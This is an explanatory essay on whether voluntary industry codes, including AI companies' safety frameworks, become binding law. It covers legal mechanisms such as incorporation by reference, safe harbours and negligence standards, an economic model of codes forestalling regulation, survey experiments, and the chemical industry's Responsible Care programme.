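# Do voluntary industry codes tend to harden into binding law?

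## What it means for a voluntary code to become law

A voluntary code is a set of rules that firms adopt without a legal duty to do so. Such codes cover advertising, chemical plants, video games, online privacy and, more recently, the most capable AI models. Industry Canada (1998), then the Canadian government's industry department, listed codes of practice, guidelines and non-regulatory agreements among the names for such codes, and treated them all as commitments that no legislation requires. The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 similarly defines a code of conduct as an agreement or set of rules "not imposed by law, regulation or administrative provision" that sets out how the traders who sign up to it will behave.

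Some of these codes later become law, and some writers on AI policy treat this as normal. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, an essay from the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Wildeford called voluntary commitments "a crucial stage in a well-established process". His model was aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices through their associations and regulators later built on them. He also concedes that a company can drop a voluntary commitment at any time. Checking how well established the process is against the record of past codes requires care about what counts as a code and what counts as becoming law.

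### Who writes the code

A single company can write a code for itself. The main examples in AI are frontier AI safety frameworks, in which companies set out how they will assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). A company can also change its own code without anyone else's agreement, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

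A trade association can write a code for its members, as the Canadian chemical industry did in 1984 with Responsible Care. The association can then expel a member that ignores the rules. Members may also be bound by a contract. *Contractual Aspects of Voluntary Codes* points out that where an association is only a loose agreement among firms, the contract is between the signatories themselves.

A government can also invite firms to sign a code. The Biden administration did this with AI companies in July 2023, and Canada published its own code for generative AI that September. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025). Firms can still refuse, though refusing a government is more conspicuous than refusing a trade association.

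*Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Protection in the European Union* (Börkey and Lévêque, 1998) sorts codes by how far public authorities take part, rather than by who wrote them. It calls codes that firms set for themselves "unilateral commitments" and divides schemes involving government into two types. In one, a public body sets the standard and firms choose whether to adopt it. In the other, the public body and the firms negotiate the targets.

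### What can happen to a code

A code hardens when lawmakers copy its content into law, or when it gains legal backing while industry still runs it. AI companies' safety frameworks are an example of copying, since they informed binding rules in the EU, California and New York. The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation, which Google, Meta and other platforms signed, gained legal backing. According to the European Commission, it has been part of the "co-regulatory framework" of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, since 1 July 2025. Backing can also come from a legal backstop, a public authority that can act when a firm ignores a self-regulatory body's decisions.

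Other codes fail, and a binding rule, usually a stricter one, replaces them. European carmakers promised in 1998 to cut the carbon dioxide emissions of new cars but fell behind, and the European Union adopted a binding regulation in 2009. Hardening and replacement can be hard to tell apart, because a law that follows a failed code may reuse much of it.

Many codes stay voluntary. American video game publishers have rated their own games since 1994, though no federal statute requires them to. A code can also prevent, weaken or delay a law by reducing demand for it. *Many Failures* (Gellman and Dixon, 2011), a history of American privacy codes for the advocacy group World Privacy Forum, argues that this happened around 2000. The codes it studied covered only part of the industry and had little enforcement, but Gellman and Dixon believe they still held regulators off until the political mood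 changed.

Even after a voluntary code becomes law, it may not stay binding. US federal AI safety requirements rested on executive orders, and a new president undid them in 2025 with orders of his own. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) names Executive Order 14179 as the order that did this.

### How a code gains legal force

A voluntary code becomes law most directly when lawmakers write its substance into a statute as a duty. If the industry later improves or weakens its code, the legal duty stays the same until lawmakers amend the statute.

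Lawmakers can avoid that problem by referring to a standard instead of copying it. In 2008 the US Congress made a toy safety standard, ASTM F963, mandatory. ASTM, a private standards organisation, still drafts the standard. According to the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the binding version is the latest one the commission has accepted, and six versions have had legal force in turn since February 2009. The commission also left some parts out. The flammability section, for instance, is not mandatory under the toy rule because separate federal rules already cover the subject.

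Laws can refer to standards much more loosely than this. *Incentives or Obligations?*, Fryc's survey of US state AI laws for the Future of Privacy Forum, describes Colorado's original AI Act, which required companies using certain AI systems to run a risk management programme in line with a recognised framework. The Act named two: the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US government's standards institute, and ISO 42001, an international standard. A state working group later proposed removing the references. California requires less, mainly that developers of frontier models disclose whether and how far they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry best practice.

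A voluntary code has benchmark status when following it counts as evidence of compliance with a binding duty. The EU's disinformation code now has this status. Article 35 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce the risks their services create, but doesn't spell out every measure. According to the European Commission's *Commission endorses the integration of the voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025), regulators may treat full adherence to the code as an appropriate way of reducing risk, and independent auditors check signatories' compliance every year. Signing is still voluntary, but a platform that doesn't sign has to show that it meets the duty in some other way.

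A safe harbour goes further, protecting a firm from some liability if it follows a named standard. In Texas, Fryc reports, a company facing a claim under the state's AI law can defend itself by showing that it complied with NIST's framework or another recognised one. Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would shield AI developers from product liability suits if they test and audit their systems to industry best practice and file a data sheet with the state attorney general. The value of a safe harbour depends on what it adds. The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 has one, but, as Gellman and Dixon observe, businesses inside and outside the programme must meet the same legal standards, and few have joined.

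Governments also give standards weight as customers. In Circular A-119, the US Office of Management and Budget (1998) told federal agencies that standards from voluntary bodies are often suitable for both procurement and regulation. In a later version, OMB explained that using these standards saves the government the cost of writing its own, lowers the price it pays for goods, and draws on private expertise. A purchasing requirement puts commercial pressure only on firms that sell to the government, but those firms may find it simplest to build everything to the same standard.

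A voluntary code can matter in court even if no legislature or agency has acted on it. To decide whether a defendant in a negligence case took reasonable care, courts often look at what others in the same trade do. Fryc cites American decisions that treat industry standards as strong evidence of what reasonable care requires, and advisory guidelines as admissible but not conclusive.

The classic statement of the limits is *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 decision by a federal appeals court in New York. In March 1928 two tugs, the Montrose and the Hooper, were each towing three coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale blew up off New Jersey, and each tug lost a barge. A government station broadcast weather forecasts by radio twice a day. Four other tows had taken shelter that afternoon after receiving the morning forecast or a similar one, and the evening forecast was worse. The crews of the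 Montrose and the Hooper missed these broadcasts because their only radios, the masters' private sets, did not work. The owner had not supplied any radios, and only one company on the coast equipped its tugs with receivers.

Hand (1932) held in *The T.J. Hooper* that following the common practice of a trade is not in itself a defence. He wrote that reasonable care is usually what people in a trade commonly do, but that a whole trade may have been too slow to adopt a cheap and available device. A trade "never may set its own tests, however persuasive be its usages", and the courts ultimately decide what care is due.

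The case did not strictly need so broad a rule. Hand noted that there was no settled custom about radios. Some tugs had them and others did not, so the court could simply say that the careful owners were right. Later judges took up the broad rule anyway and were still citing Hand for it in the 1990s. The rule means that a firm that follows a weak voluntary code may still be negligent, and that a code joined only by the more careful firms can become evidence against the rest.

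This applies to varying degrees outside the United States. Börkey and Lévêque report that in Canada a chemical company's breach of Responsible Care could count against it in a lawsuit over pollution, even though the code itself had no legal value, whereas in France industry codes had no influence on court decisions. Under EU consumer law, a trader that advertises its adherence to a code and then breaks it may be guilty of a misleading practice if the breach is likely to sway a consumer's decision. But the commitment must be firm and verifiable, not aspirational, which gives a cautious company some reason to keep its promises vague.

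### Why a simple count misleads

Nobody has a good list of voluntary codes from which to count how many became law. The OECD's *Codes of Corporate Conduct* (2001) covers 246 codes. Companies issued 118 of them, business associations issued 92, and most of the rest came from partnerships that included unions and campaign groups. But the OECD warns that its collection is neither random nor representative, because it depended on who chose to send material in.

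Even a single agency can struggle to count its own voluntary schemes. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs programmes that encourage firms and others to do more for the environment than the law requires. It reported about 75 of them in December 2003 and 133 in November 2005, but staff told the agency's inspectors that the number had barely changed and the definition had widened. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Voluntary Programs Could Benefit from Internal Policy Controls* (2007) listed 54. When the inspectors asked the agency's offices to list their programmes, most of the offices asked how to define one. If ten of these programmes had become regulations, the rate of hardening would be about 19 per cent on the lowest count and 8 per cent on the highest.

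It is also unclear what should count as one code. Börkey and Lévêque cite a United Nations inventory of 88 collective environmental commitments around the world. Of these, 44 were in the chemical industry, and 40 of those were national versions of Responsible Care, which could be counted as 40 codes or as one.

Most of the American privacy schemes that Gellman and Dixon studied had disappeared by 2011. The original documents were often impossible to find, and Gellman and Dixon suspected that other schemes had gone "without a trace". If the codes that vanish are mostly ones that never became law, a list of the survivors will make hardening look more common than it is. An industry group's own account of why its code ended can also mislead. The Individual Reference Services Group, an association of companies that sold information for identifying and locating people, closed in 2001, saying that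 a new law had made its code unnecessary, but the law did not cover its members. A researcher who took the announcement at face value would record that law had replaced the code, when in fact nothing had.

The answer also depends on how long one waits before classifying a code. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Disinformation* dates the code's first version to 2018, a stronger version to 2022 and its endorsement under the Digital Services Act to 2025. A count made in 2021 would have listed it as voluntary. Canada's AI code shows the opposite risk. The Canadian Marketing Association's *Canada releases voluntary generative AI Code* (2023) described it as a bridge until Parliament adopted the AI legislation in Bill C-27. In 2023 it would have been reasonable to expect the code to harden soon, but the bill died in January 2025.

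The hardest problem is telling whether a code caused the law that followed it. Congress made the toy standard mandatory after nearly a year of hearings and debate, according to ASTM's *Safer Children's Toys*, and it seems likely that some toy safety law would have passed without ASTM's standard. If so, the standard shaped much of the law's content but had little to do with Congress's decision to legislate.

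The code and the law often have a common cause. Firms tend to write codes under regulatory threat, meaning they believe a binding rule may come if they do not act. The Canadian chemical industry started Responsible Care when it feared new legislation after a run of accidents, and the American privacy codes appeared when the Federal Trade Commission began to take an interest. The same pressure may later produce the law, while the code contributes nothing or even delays it. A code that delayed a binding law for ten years and then supplied its wording would still be counted as a case of hardening.

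## When a code keeps a law away: the theory and the experiments

The threat of regulation can push an industry to write a code, and a good enough code can remove the threat. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (1998; published in the *Journal of Law and Economics* in 2000), Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett built an economic model of when this works. The model is about pollution, but they expected it to apply more widely. In one of their examples, six large Wall Street securities firms agreed in March 1995 to tighten their controls on derivatives sales, hoping to avoid legal restrictions.

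### The three stages of the model

The model has a few identical firms and many more identical consumers, who buy the firms' product and suffer from their pollution.

In the first stage, firms choose whether to cut pollution voluntarily and by how much. They can't undo the cut later. A firm might build it into its machinery, or sell a conservation group the right to dictate how it logs a forest. Maxwell and colleagues note that a cut firms could reverse would have no strategic effect. Irreversibility is a demanding assumption, and a published promise that a company can withdraw does not meet it.

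In the second stage, consumers see what the firms have done and decide whether to campaign for a law. A campaign has a fixed cost, because people must find out what the pollution does to them, identify a policy that would help and agree on how to lobby for it. In the model, firms have no organising cost because they are few and know their own business. If consumers campaign, both sides spend money on lobbying, and the strictness of the law depends on how much each spends. The law can add to the firms' voluntary cut in pollution but can't reverse it.

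In the third stage, firms decide how much to produce, at costs that rise with the total cut in pollution.

Everyone looks ahead. Before choosing a code, firms work out what law they would face without one, and how large a code would persuade consumers to stay at home. Suppose that V is the voluntary cut and T is the total cut that consumers would get by campaigning after it. Consumers stay at home if

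U(V) ≥ U(T) − m − f

where U is the benefit they get from a given cut, after allowing for higher prices, m is what they would spend on lobbying and f is the organising cost. V can be well below T and still satisfy this condition, because consumers get the code for nothing and have to pay for the law. Firms will offer such a code only if it leaves them at least as much profit as having no code, fighting the law and then complying with it.

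### A worked example

This example uses illustrative numbers and ignores lobbying costs. A law would give campaigners protection worth 10 and cost firms 10. A code worth v to campaigners costs firms v. Once such a code is in place, a law would add protection worth 10 − v/2.

Campaigners will organise only if the law would add more than f, the cost of organising. The smallest code that keeps them from organising is therefore v = 2(10 − f).

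| Organising cost | Smallest code that prevents a campaign | What happens | Cost to firms | Campaigners' gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | No code, no law | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 6 | Code, no law | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 14 | Law, no code | 10 | 7 |

If organising a campaign costs 12, it costs more than the law is worth to campaigners, so firms face no law even if they do nothing. If organising costs 7, a code that costs firms 6 is enough to prevent a law, because the law would then add only 7, no more than the campaign costs. If organising costs 3, firms would have to spend 14 on a code to avoid a law that costs them 10, so they accept the law. In this example, a code prevents a law only when organising costs between 5 and 10. Within that range, the code gets stronger as organising gets cheaper, but below 5 firms offer no code.

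Every version of the model has an upper limit to the range, but some have no lower limit. Lobbying costs deter campaigners just as organising costs do. If organising were free but lobbying cost campaigners 6, a code of 8 would keep them from campaigning, and firms would prefer it to the law. Maxwell and colleagues show that forestalling a law can be profitable even when organising costs nothing, depending on how expensive lobbying would be.

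The range of cases in which a code can keep a law away also depends on whether firms can act together. Each firm would like to benefit from the code while its rivals bear the expense. Firms still show some restraint without coordination, because a firm may see that its own contribution will decide whether there is a campaign for a law. But firms acting separately can't sustain codes as strong as those they could agree on together, so they fail to prevent a campaign when one is fairly easy to organise and only a strong code would stop it. Trade associations have an obvious role in coordinating firms.

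### Who gains when no law comes

In the middle row of the table, both sides do better than they would with a law and no code. Firms pay 6 instead of 10. Campaigners get protection worth 6 at no cost, whereas a law would give them protection worth 10 at a cost of 7. Maxwell and colleagues prove that, under one further condition, both sides do better whenever firms in their model choose to forestall a law.

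Firms gain from the code, since otherwise they would not offer it. Consumers gain too, whether or not they campaign for a law. If they campaigned despite the code, they would end up with more total protection than if there had been no code, because the code adds more protection than it takes away from the law. They would also spend less on lobbying. If they choose not to campaign, they must be at least as well off as they would have been by campaigning.

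The further condition is that lobbying by one side has little effect on how much an extra dollar of lobbying achieves for the other. If a code made firms' lobbying much better at blunting the consumers' efforts, the consumers' threat would weaken, and firms might be able to placate them by conceding little. Maxwell and colleagues say there is no general reason to expect the effect to be positive or negative, so they assume only that it is small.

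Even where the condition holds, "better off" only means better off than under the law that politics would have produced. In the model, that law is weaker than the socially best one, because consumers are numerous and each has a strong incentive to leave the lobbying to others. A code can be weaker still. In the example, protection falls from 10 to 6, and campaigners gain only because they save the 7 they would have spent. The model assumes that all consumers share the cost of the campaign, but in practice most of the people a law protects never campaign for it, so they would lose 4 under the code.

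The model leads to two slightly surprising policy conclusions. Competition authorities should let firms coordinate on cutting pollution, since this produces more beneficial codes, and governments should be wary of subsidising consumer campaigns. In the example, lowering the organising cost from 6 to 4 would replace a code worth 8 with a law worth 10. Campaigners would gain 6 after costs instead of 8, and firms would pay 10 instead of 8. The bystanders, however, would again prefer the law.

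The model also has only one round. Lyon, one of its three creators, later argued in *'Green' Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003), an article for the magazine *Regulation*, that the public is unlikely to lose from a weak code because campaigners can come back later with the resources they have saved. That is reasonable if campaigners quickly find out that a code is disappointing. Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, modelled firms, activists and regulators over time, and found that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays. If the harm continues during those delays, the option of coming back is worth less than Lyon suggests.

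### Toxic chemicals in the American states

Maxwell and colleagues tested one prediction of their model, that firms restrain themselves more when they face a greater threat of regulation. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of the toxic chemicals that US manufacturers release. Federal law has required firms to report these releases since 1987. They studied 17 chemicals that the EPA was asking firms to cut through a voluntary scheme, the 33/50 Program. They describe releases of these chemicals as unregulated at the time. Total releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 40 per cent between 1987 and 1992.

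For each state and year, they divided releases of the 17 chemicals by the value of goods shipped by the main industries responsible. Regulatory threat can't be observed directly, so they used membership of two environmental groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council, as a proxy. Membership averaged 2.2 people per thousand residents. They reasoned that members care about pollution and already have an organisation, which would make it easier for them to campaign.

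Membership may itself depend on pollution, for instance if people who care about the environment move to cleaner states. Maxwell and colleagues therefore used two-stage least squares. They first predicted each state's membership from other characteristics, including education and the Republican share of the 1988 presidential vote. They then estimated how releases varied with predicted membership, controlling for population, income, land and water area, the size of the industries and the passage of time.

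One extra member per thousand residents was associated with lower releases per dollar of shipments, by about 5 per cent of the average. The effect is modest and only just statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The time trend was much larger, with releases per dollar falling each year by about 9 per cent of the average, whatever a state's membership.

Some of that trend may also reflect regulatory threat. The inventory gave campaigners information they would otherwise have had to gather, and in the model firms usually show more restraint when organising is easier. But the trend also includes the effects of new technology and anything else that changed across the country. Firms may also have worried about investors. Maxwell and colleagues cite a finding by Hamilton that the stock value of reporting firms fell by $4.1 million on the day the data first came out. These voluntary cuts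 also followed a law that made firms disclose what they released.

The estimate for membership is reliable only if education and voting affect releases solely through membership. That is doubtful, because well-educated states may have cleaner kinds of industry.

Maxwell and colleagues offer two other pieces of evidence. Releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 42 per cent from 1991 to 1994, against 22 per cent for the other chemicals in the inventory. They suggest that firms took the EPA's programme as a sign that federal rules might follow. They also found that emission rates converged in every state except Montana, where firms released, if anything, more per dollar of goods. They think organising there may have remained too expensive for firms to feel threatened, and point to the Anaconda Copper company's long dominance of the state. This explanation fits their model, but many others could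 also explain why one state differed.

A bigger limitation here is that the study did not cover laws. It provides some evidence that firms do more when they feel threatened, but it can't show whether any state would have regulated these chemicals if firms had done less.

### Asking voters, activists and officials

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested the other half of the argument, that hearing about a code makes people less keen on a law. They ran survey experiments with the groups whose demands might lead to a law. The activists were 2,374 people connected with the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, and 1,722 people who had signed an online petition on climate change. The other samples were 1,708 American adults and two groups of government officials and their staff, of 923 and 608 people.

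Malhotra and colleagues asked each person about some of six environmental issues. On cars, for example, they first asked whether people wanted a federal rule requiring every new car to get at least 60 miles per gallon by 2020. They then asked people to suppose that car companies had voluntarily agreed to a lower figure, and repeated the question. The agreement was either strong (50 miles per gallon) or weak (40, close to the existing requirement), and either all the companies or half of them had joined. Each person answered for both levels of participation. The researchers converted the answers to a scale of support from 0 to 100.

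Codes that covered the whole industry had large effects. A strong code lowered support for the law by about 20 points among the Audubon group, 17 to 19 among the petition signers and 11 or 12 among the first sample of officials. Weak codes had most of the same effect, lowering support by 13 to 16, 10 to 13 and 7 to 10 points in the same three groups. Members of the public also became less supportive, and did not distinguish between strong and weak codes. A firm may therefore be able to forestall a law at little cost, which is worrying for everyone else. In Maxwell and colleagues' model, consumers know exactly what a code is worth to them. If real voters don't, a code can keep a law away without giving them much in return, and the model's proof that consumers gain no longer applies.

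When only half the companies joined, support for the law fell by 3 points at most, and in some comparisons it did not fall at all. With the second sample of officials, Malhotra and colleagues varied participation more finely, between 50 and 100 per cent. Support fell by around 5 points when three quarters of companies took part, 8 when 95 per cent did and 13 when all of them did. The last 5 per cent of companies accounted for more than a third of the 13-point fall, so free riders are a serious problem for a trade association even when nearly every company has joined.

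Some of the gap between full and partial codes may come from the design of the experiment. People who had just read about a code that every company joined were unimpressed by one that only half of them joined. In the first scenario each person saw, on the first issue, the half-industry codes lowered support by 6 to 8 points in the Audubon group and by 4 among the first sample of officials. Outside a survey, people usually hear about one code, with no better one to compare it to, so a partial code may do more to forestall a law than the headline results suggest. In their 2017 working paper, Malhotra and colleagues wrote that the effect appeared "only when nearly all companies" joined. In the published abstract, they made the more cautious claim that it was strongest when all companies joined.

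Asking people for their opinion beforehand may also have changed how they reacted to the code. Malhotra and colleagues checked this in 2018 with two further experiments, each with about 2,000 people. Some participants skipped the opening question, which made little difference to the results.

### When a company's example raises support for a law

Malhotra and colleagues had found that people who hear that companies have changed their practices might think the problem is being dealt with and see less need for a law. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, considered whether such news might instead lead people to see the problem as one that needs a law. In two studies, they found that announced changes could increase support for legislation, though the effect differed with people's political orientation. They suggest that legislators could cite corporate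 endorsements when arguing for a bill.

The two sets of experiments concerned different laws, which may explain much of the disagreement. Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws that went well beyond the code. Car companies promised 40 or 50 miles per gallon, and the law would have required 60. Food companies promised to label genetically modified food, and the law would have banned it. They did not ask participants whether the government should make the labels compulsory. Dana and Nadler, by contrast, studied support for laws that would require the practices companies had already adopted. The American Bar Foundation's description of their project gives the example of whether McDonald's customers become more willing to support a ban on cages after the company gives up eggs from caged hens.

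Both results could therefore be right, because a code may reduce demand for a stricter law while increasing demand for a law that copies the code. If so, a code could become binding law even though it helped prevent a stricter one.

It may also matter whether a whole industry acts together or a single firm moves ahead of its rivals, a distinction Lyon draws. Politicians may conclude that the worst of the problem is solved when a whole industry adopts a code, as the chemical industry did with Responsible Care. If one firm moves alone, they may conclude that the others could do the same at modest cost.

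Lyon's example of the second case is DuPont, the leading producer of chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 international agreement, called for halving production by 1999. After stronger scientific evidence appeared in March 1988, DuPont volunteered to stop production completely by 1999. In June 1990 governments amended the agreement to end production by 2000. Lyon writes that many people credited DuPont with motivating the tighter rule. The rule also suited the company, because chlorofluorocarbons had become a low-margin product and DuPont was well ahead in developing substitutes. The new science would have pushed governments in the same direction anyway, so it is hard to know how much DuPont's promise added.

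Partial participation alone does not explain Dana and Nadler's result. In Malhotra and colleagues' experiments, codes that covered half an industry generally had little effect on support for a law and did not clearly raise it. Something else must have raised support in Dana and Nadler's study, such as the information that a practice is affordable or the endorsement of a company people know. Malhotra and colleagues did not name any companies. An experiment that varied both how strict the law was and which companies were named would help separate these explanations.

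None of this shows what a legislature would do. Malhotra and colleagues surveyed mostly local officials, and federal officials made up only 11 per cent of the first sample and 6 per cent of the second. Fewer than one in ten of those invited to each survey completed it. Respondents were told to suppose that the codes were real, with no campaigner to point out the loopholes and no record of broken promises. The surveys also measured opinions, while the model depends on whether anyone will pay to organise. An Audubon member whose support drops by 20 points might still donate to the campaign, and a legislator who still likes a bill might never get to vote on it.

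Bills also fail for reasons that have nothing to do with codes. In early 1993 the Clinton administration proposed several versions of an energy tax to limit climate change. The administration met fierce political resistance and had given up by June. Later that year it announced a climate plan built around subsidies and voluntary programmes. Lyon argues that American government programmes of this kind tend to appear where there is no serious regulatory threat, because officials turn to them when they can't get anything stronger. The tax had failed before the voluntary programmes began, but someone who saw only that there were programmes and no tax might think the programmes had kept the tax away.

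## The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme and its security code

American chemical plants must report their toxic releases, so researchers can check whether firms that joined Responsible Care, the industry's code, polluted less than firms that stayed out. Few voluntary codes have been tested this way. Several major laws have also appeared during the code's lifetime. A federal rule followed its later security section in 2007 and lapsed in 2023, but the code remained in place.

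### From Canada to the United States

Responsible Care began in Canada in 1984, under the threat of new legislation. That December, a toxic gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, reportedly killed about 3,800 people and injured at least 150,000, according to *DHS Is Taking Steps to Enhance Security at Chemical Facilities* (2006), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor.

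Bhopal hurt the whole chemical industry's reputation, not just Union Carbide's. In American polls, the share of people with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. King and Lenox recount in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that, according to industry polling, only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between companies. A careful company could therefore suffer for a rival's accident and could do little about it alone.

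The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade body, adopted the Canadian idea. GAO dates the American programme to 1988, while King and Lenox date it to October 1989, when members ratified it. The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, made taking part a condition of membership.

Members accepted ten guiding principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes covered emergency planning with local communities, pollution prevention, process safety (preventing leaks, fires and explosions), workers' health, distribution, and the handling of products by suppliers and customers. They specified practices rather than results. The pollution code, for instance, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but gave no figure. King and Lenox point out that a firm could meet this requirement by redesigning its production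 process or by using less paper in its offices.

Enforcement was gentle. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive, which nobody outside the firm had to check. The association's policy was to remove members that persistently ignored the programme, but it had not expelled anyone for this when King and Lenox wrote, a decade after the launch. This was partly because antitrust law often limits how far competitors can punish one another. The association relied instead on meetings where executives with poor results might feel embarrassed in front of their peers, an approach one of its board members described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". It had also recently begun offering help to slow members.

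### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox (2000) followed 3,606 chemical facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members of Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

Raw emissions would have been a poor measure, because big plants pollute more than small ones and some products are dirtier to make than others. The chemicals also differ enormously in how dangerous they are. King and Lenox first weighted each of 246 chemicals by toxicity, using the amounts at which federal law requires firms to report a spill. That amount is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then estimated, for each narrow branch of the industry in each year, the emissions to expect from a plant of a given size:

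expected emissions = a + b × size + c × size²

where size is based on the number of employees and a, b and c are estimated from the data. A plant's relative emissions are its actual emissions minus the expected figure, put on a standard scale. A positive score means that the plant was dirtier than similar plants of its size. For each firm, King and Lenox averaged the scores of its plants, giving more weight to the larger ones.

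In 1990, members had higher relative emissions than non-members and tended to work in dirtier branches of the industry. They were also larger, more focused on chemicals and better known (King and Lenox asked business students which company names and brands they recognised). Such firms have the most to gain from a better reputation for the industry, or from a membership that makes poor performers look like other firms.

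Members did not catch up with non-members after joining. Between 1990 and 1996 they improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members, even after King and Lenox allowed for size, starting emissions and other differences. In a separate comparison with the years before 1990, the industry as a whole cut its emissions faster, but members continued at about the same pace as before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing attention to the firms outside it.

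The result is better evidence that the programme failed to help than that it did harm. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. But that test relied only on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it was unlikely to detect an effect. Members may also have reported their releases more fully than other firms, or produced more per worker, and either would make them look dirtier than they were.

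Data covering a longer period show a similar result. Among 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001, membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9 per cent compared with statistically equivalent plants whose owners had not joined. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the difference equals nearly four years of that decline.

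This estimate is meant to correct for the possibility that dirty firms may be keener to join. Like the study of the American states by Maxwell and colleagues, it uses instrumental variables, which are other factors that predict participation. One set was the characteristics of the same firm's other plants. Another combined the firm's membership of the association before Responsible Care began with the participation rate in its branch of the industry. Both sets are open to doubt, because a firm with careless head-office managers may have careless plants everywhere, and firms that joined a trade association in the early 1980s may have differed from others in ways that still mattered in the 1990s. Still, only a large bias could make a worthwhile reduction look like an increase of 16 per cent.

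King and Lenox explain that a safety programme could make pollution worse because membership works as a kind of insurance. A firm under pressure from campaigners or regulators can point to the code, and once the pressure eases it may spend less on cutting pollution. They contrast this with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's own safety body. The institute twice gave the federal regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Unlike Responsible Care, the institute therefore had a legal backstop.

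### The industry's answer

The industry had a partial defence, since toxicity-weighted emissions from the plants King and Lenox studied fell by nearly half over the decade. The codes also covered things that emissions data don't measure, such as worker accidents and emergency planning. But some industry leaders were already publicly admitting that the programme's results had been disappointing, and the association was moving towards outside verification.

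The programme changed substantially from 2002, and by the time of GAO's 2006 report, members had to undergo periodic audits by independent third parties. Both sets of pollution data end before these audits could have had much effect, so the findings apply to the older programme and can't show whether certification fixed its problems.

Chemical distributors had tightened their own code earlier. Their association began its programme in 1991, and from January 1998 it required every member to pass an on-site check by an outside reviewer every three years. It expelled 20 companies that failed to comply, a large number for a body that had 253 members in 2005. Expulsion was evidently possible under competition law.

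Stricter checks can also lead participants to leave. The Synthetic Organic Chemical Manufacturers Association, which represents mostly small businesses, stopped requiring its members to follow Responsible Care in October 2005 and replaced it with its own programme. The new programme still covered security but required outside verification only at facilities subject to the federal accident-prevention rule. GAO does not attribute the change to the audits, but two industry associations told it that complying with voluntary programmes was very costly.

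### The environmental laws that came in the same years

There is little sign that Responsible Care supplied the content of the main environmental laws of the period or delayed them. This is clearest for the earliest, the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which Congress passed in 1986, two years after Bhopal. The act made firms tell local emergency officials what hazardous chemicals they stored and report their toxic releases. The American association had not yet adopted Responsible Care, so the programme's codes could not have shaped or delayed the law. If anything, the law influenced the programme, because the public release data showed outsiders which companies were polluting.

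The accident-prevention rules are harder to judge. In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require new federal rules on chemical accidents. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration's 1992 workplace rule requires firms to assess and address the hazards of their processes. The EPA's 1996 rule requires them to work out their worst possible release, run a prevention programme with training and maintenance, and prepare an emergency plan.

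Responsible Care also had codes on process safety and emergency response, but the overlap is weak evidence of copying, because anyone trying to prevent leaks would probably start with hazard assessment, maintenance and training. The programme did not prevent legislation either, as Congress acted about a year after members ratified it. The code could conceivably have softened or slowed the detailed rules in the following years, but no specific evidence supports that.

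The law also covered far more plants than the code. About 15,000 facilities fell under the EPA rule in the early 2000s. According to 2004 GAO testimony, members of the American Chemistry Council ran roughly 1,000 of them, or 7 per cent, so even a perfect code would have left out most of the places where an accident could happen.

The EPA is revising its accident rule again. It published a proposal titled "Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention" in February 2026, and Utah Physicians for a Healthy Environment (2026) and other groups filed comments opposing it in May.

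There is no good evidence linking Responsible Care to the 2016 reform of the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main US law on the chemicals themselves. The programme had a code on product stewardship, which touches the same subject, and the reform came more than 25 years after the programme started. That gap is consistent with the code having delayed the law, but it is equally consistent with many other explanations, including ordinary deadlock in Congress. The reformed law has also been difficult to implement. *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026), by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, describes an EPA that is falling further behind its statutory deadlines and may lose resources.

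If a code forestalls laws, the effect would show mainly in laws that never passed, which are much harder to trace than the ones that did. The record rules out a strong claim that Responsible Care protected the industry from regulation, but not the possibility that some bill would have gone further without it.

### A security code after September 2001

The attacks of 11 September 2001 exposed a gap in both the law and the code. The Congressional Research Service (2005) noted that the 1986 and 1990 laws dealt with accidental releases and did not explicitly address terrorism.

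The American Chemistry Council added a security code to Responsible Care in June 2002. Members had to assess each site's vulnerability using an approved method, then write a plan, carry it out and have an independent party confirm that they had done so. The code also covered computer systems and the transport of chemicals. According to the council, 95 per cent of members had affirmed by October 2005 that they had a security management system.

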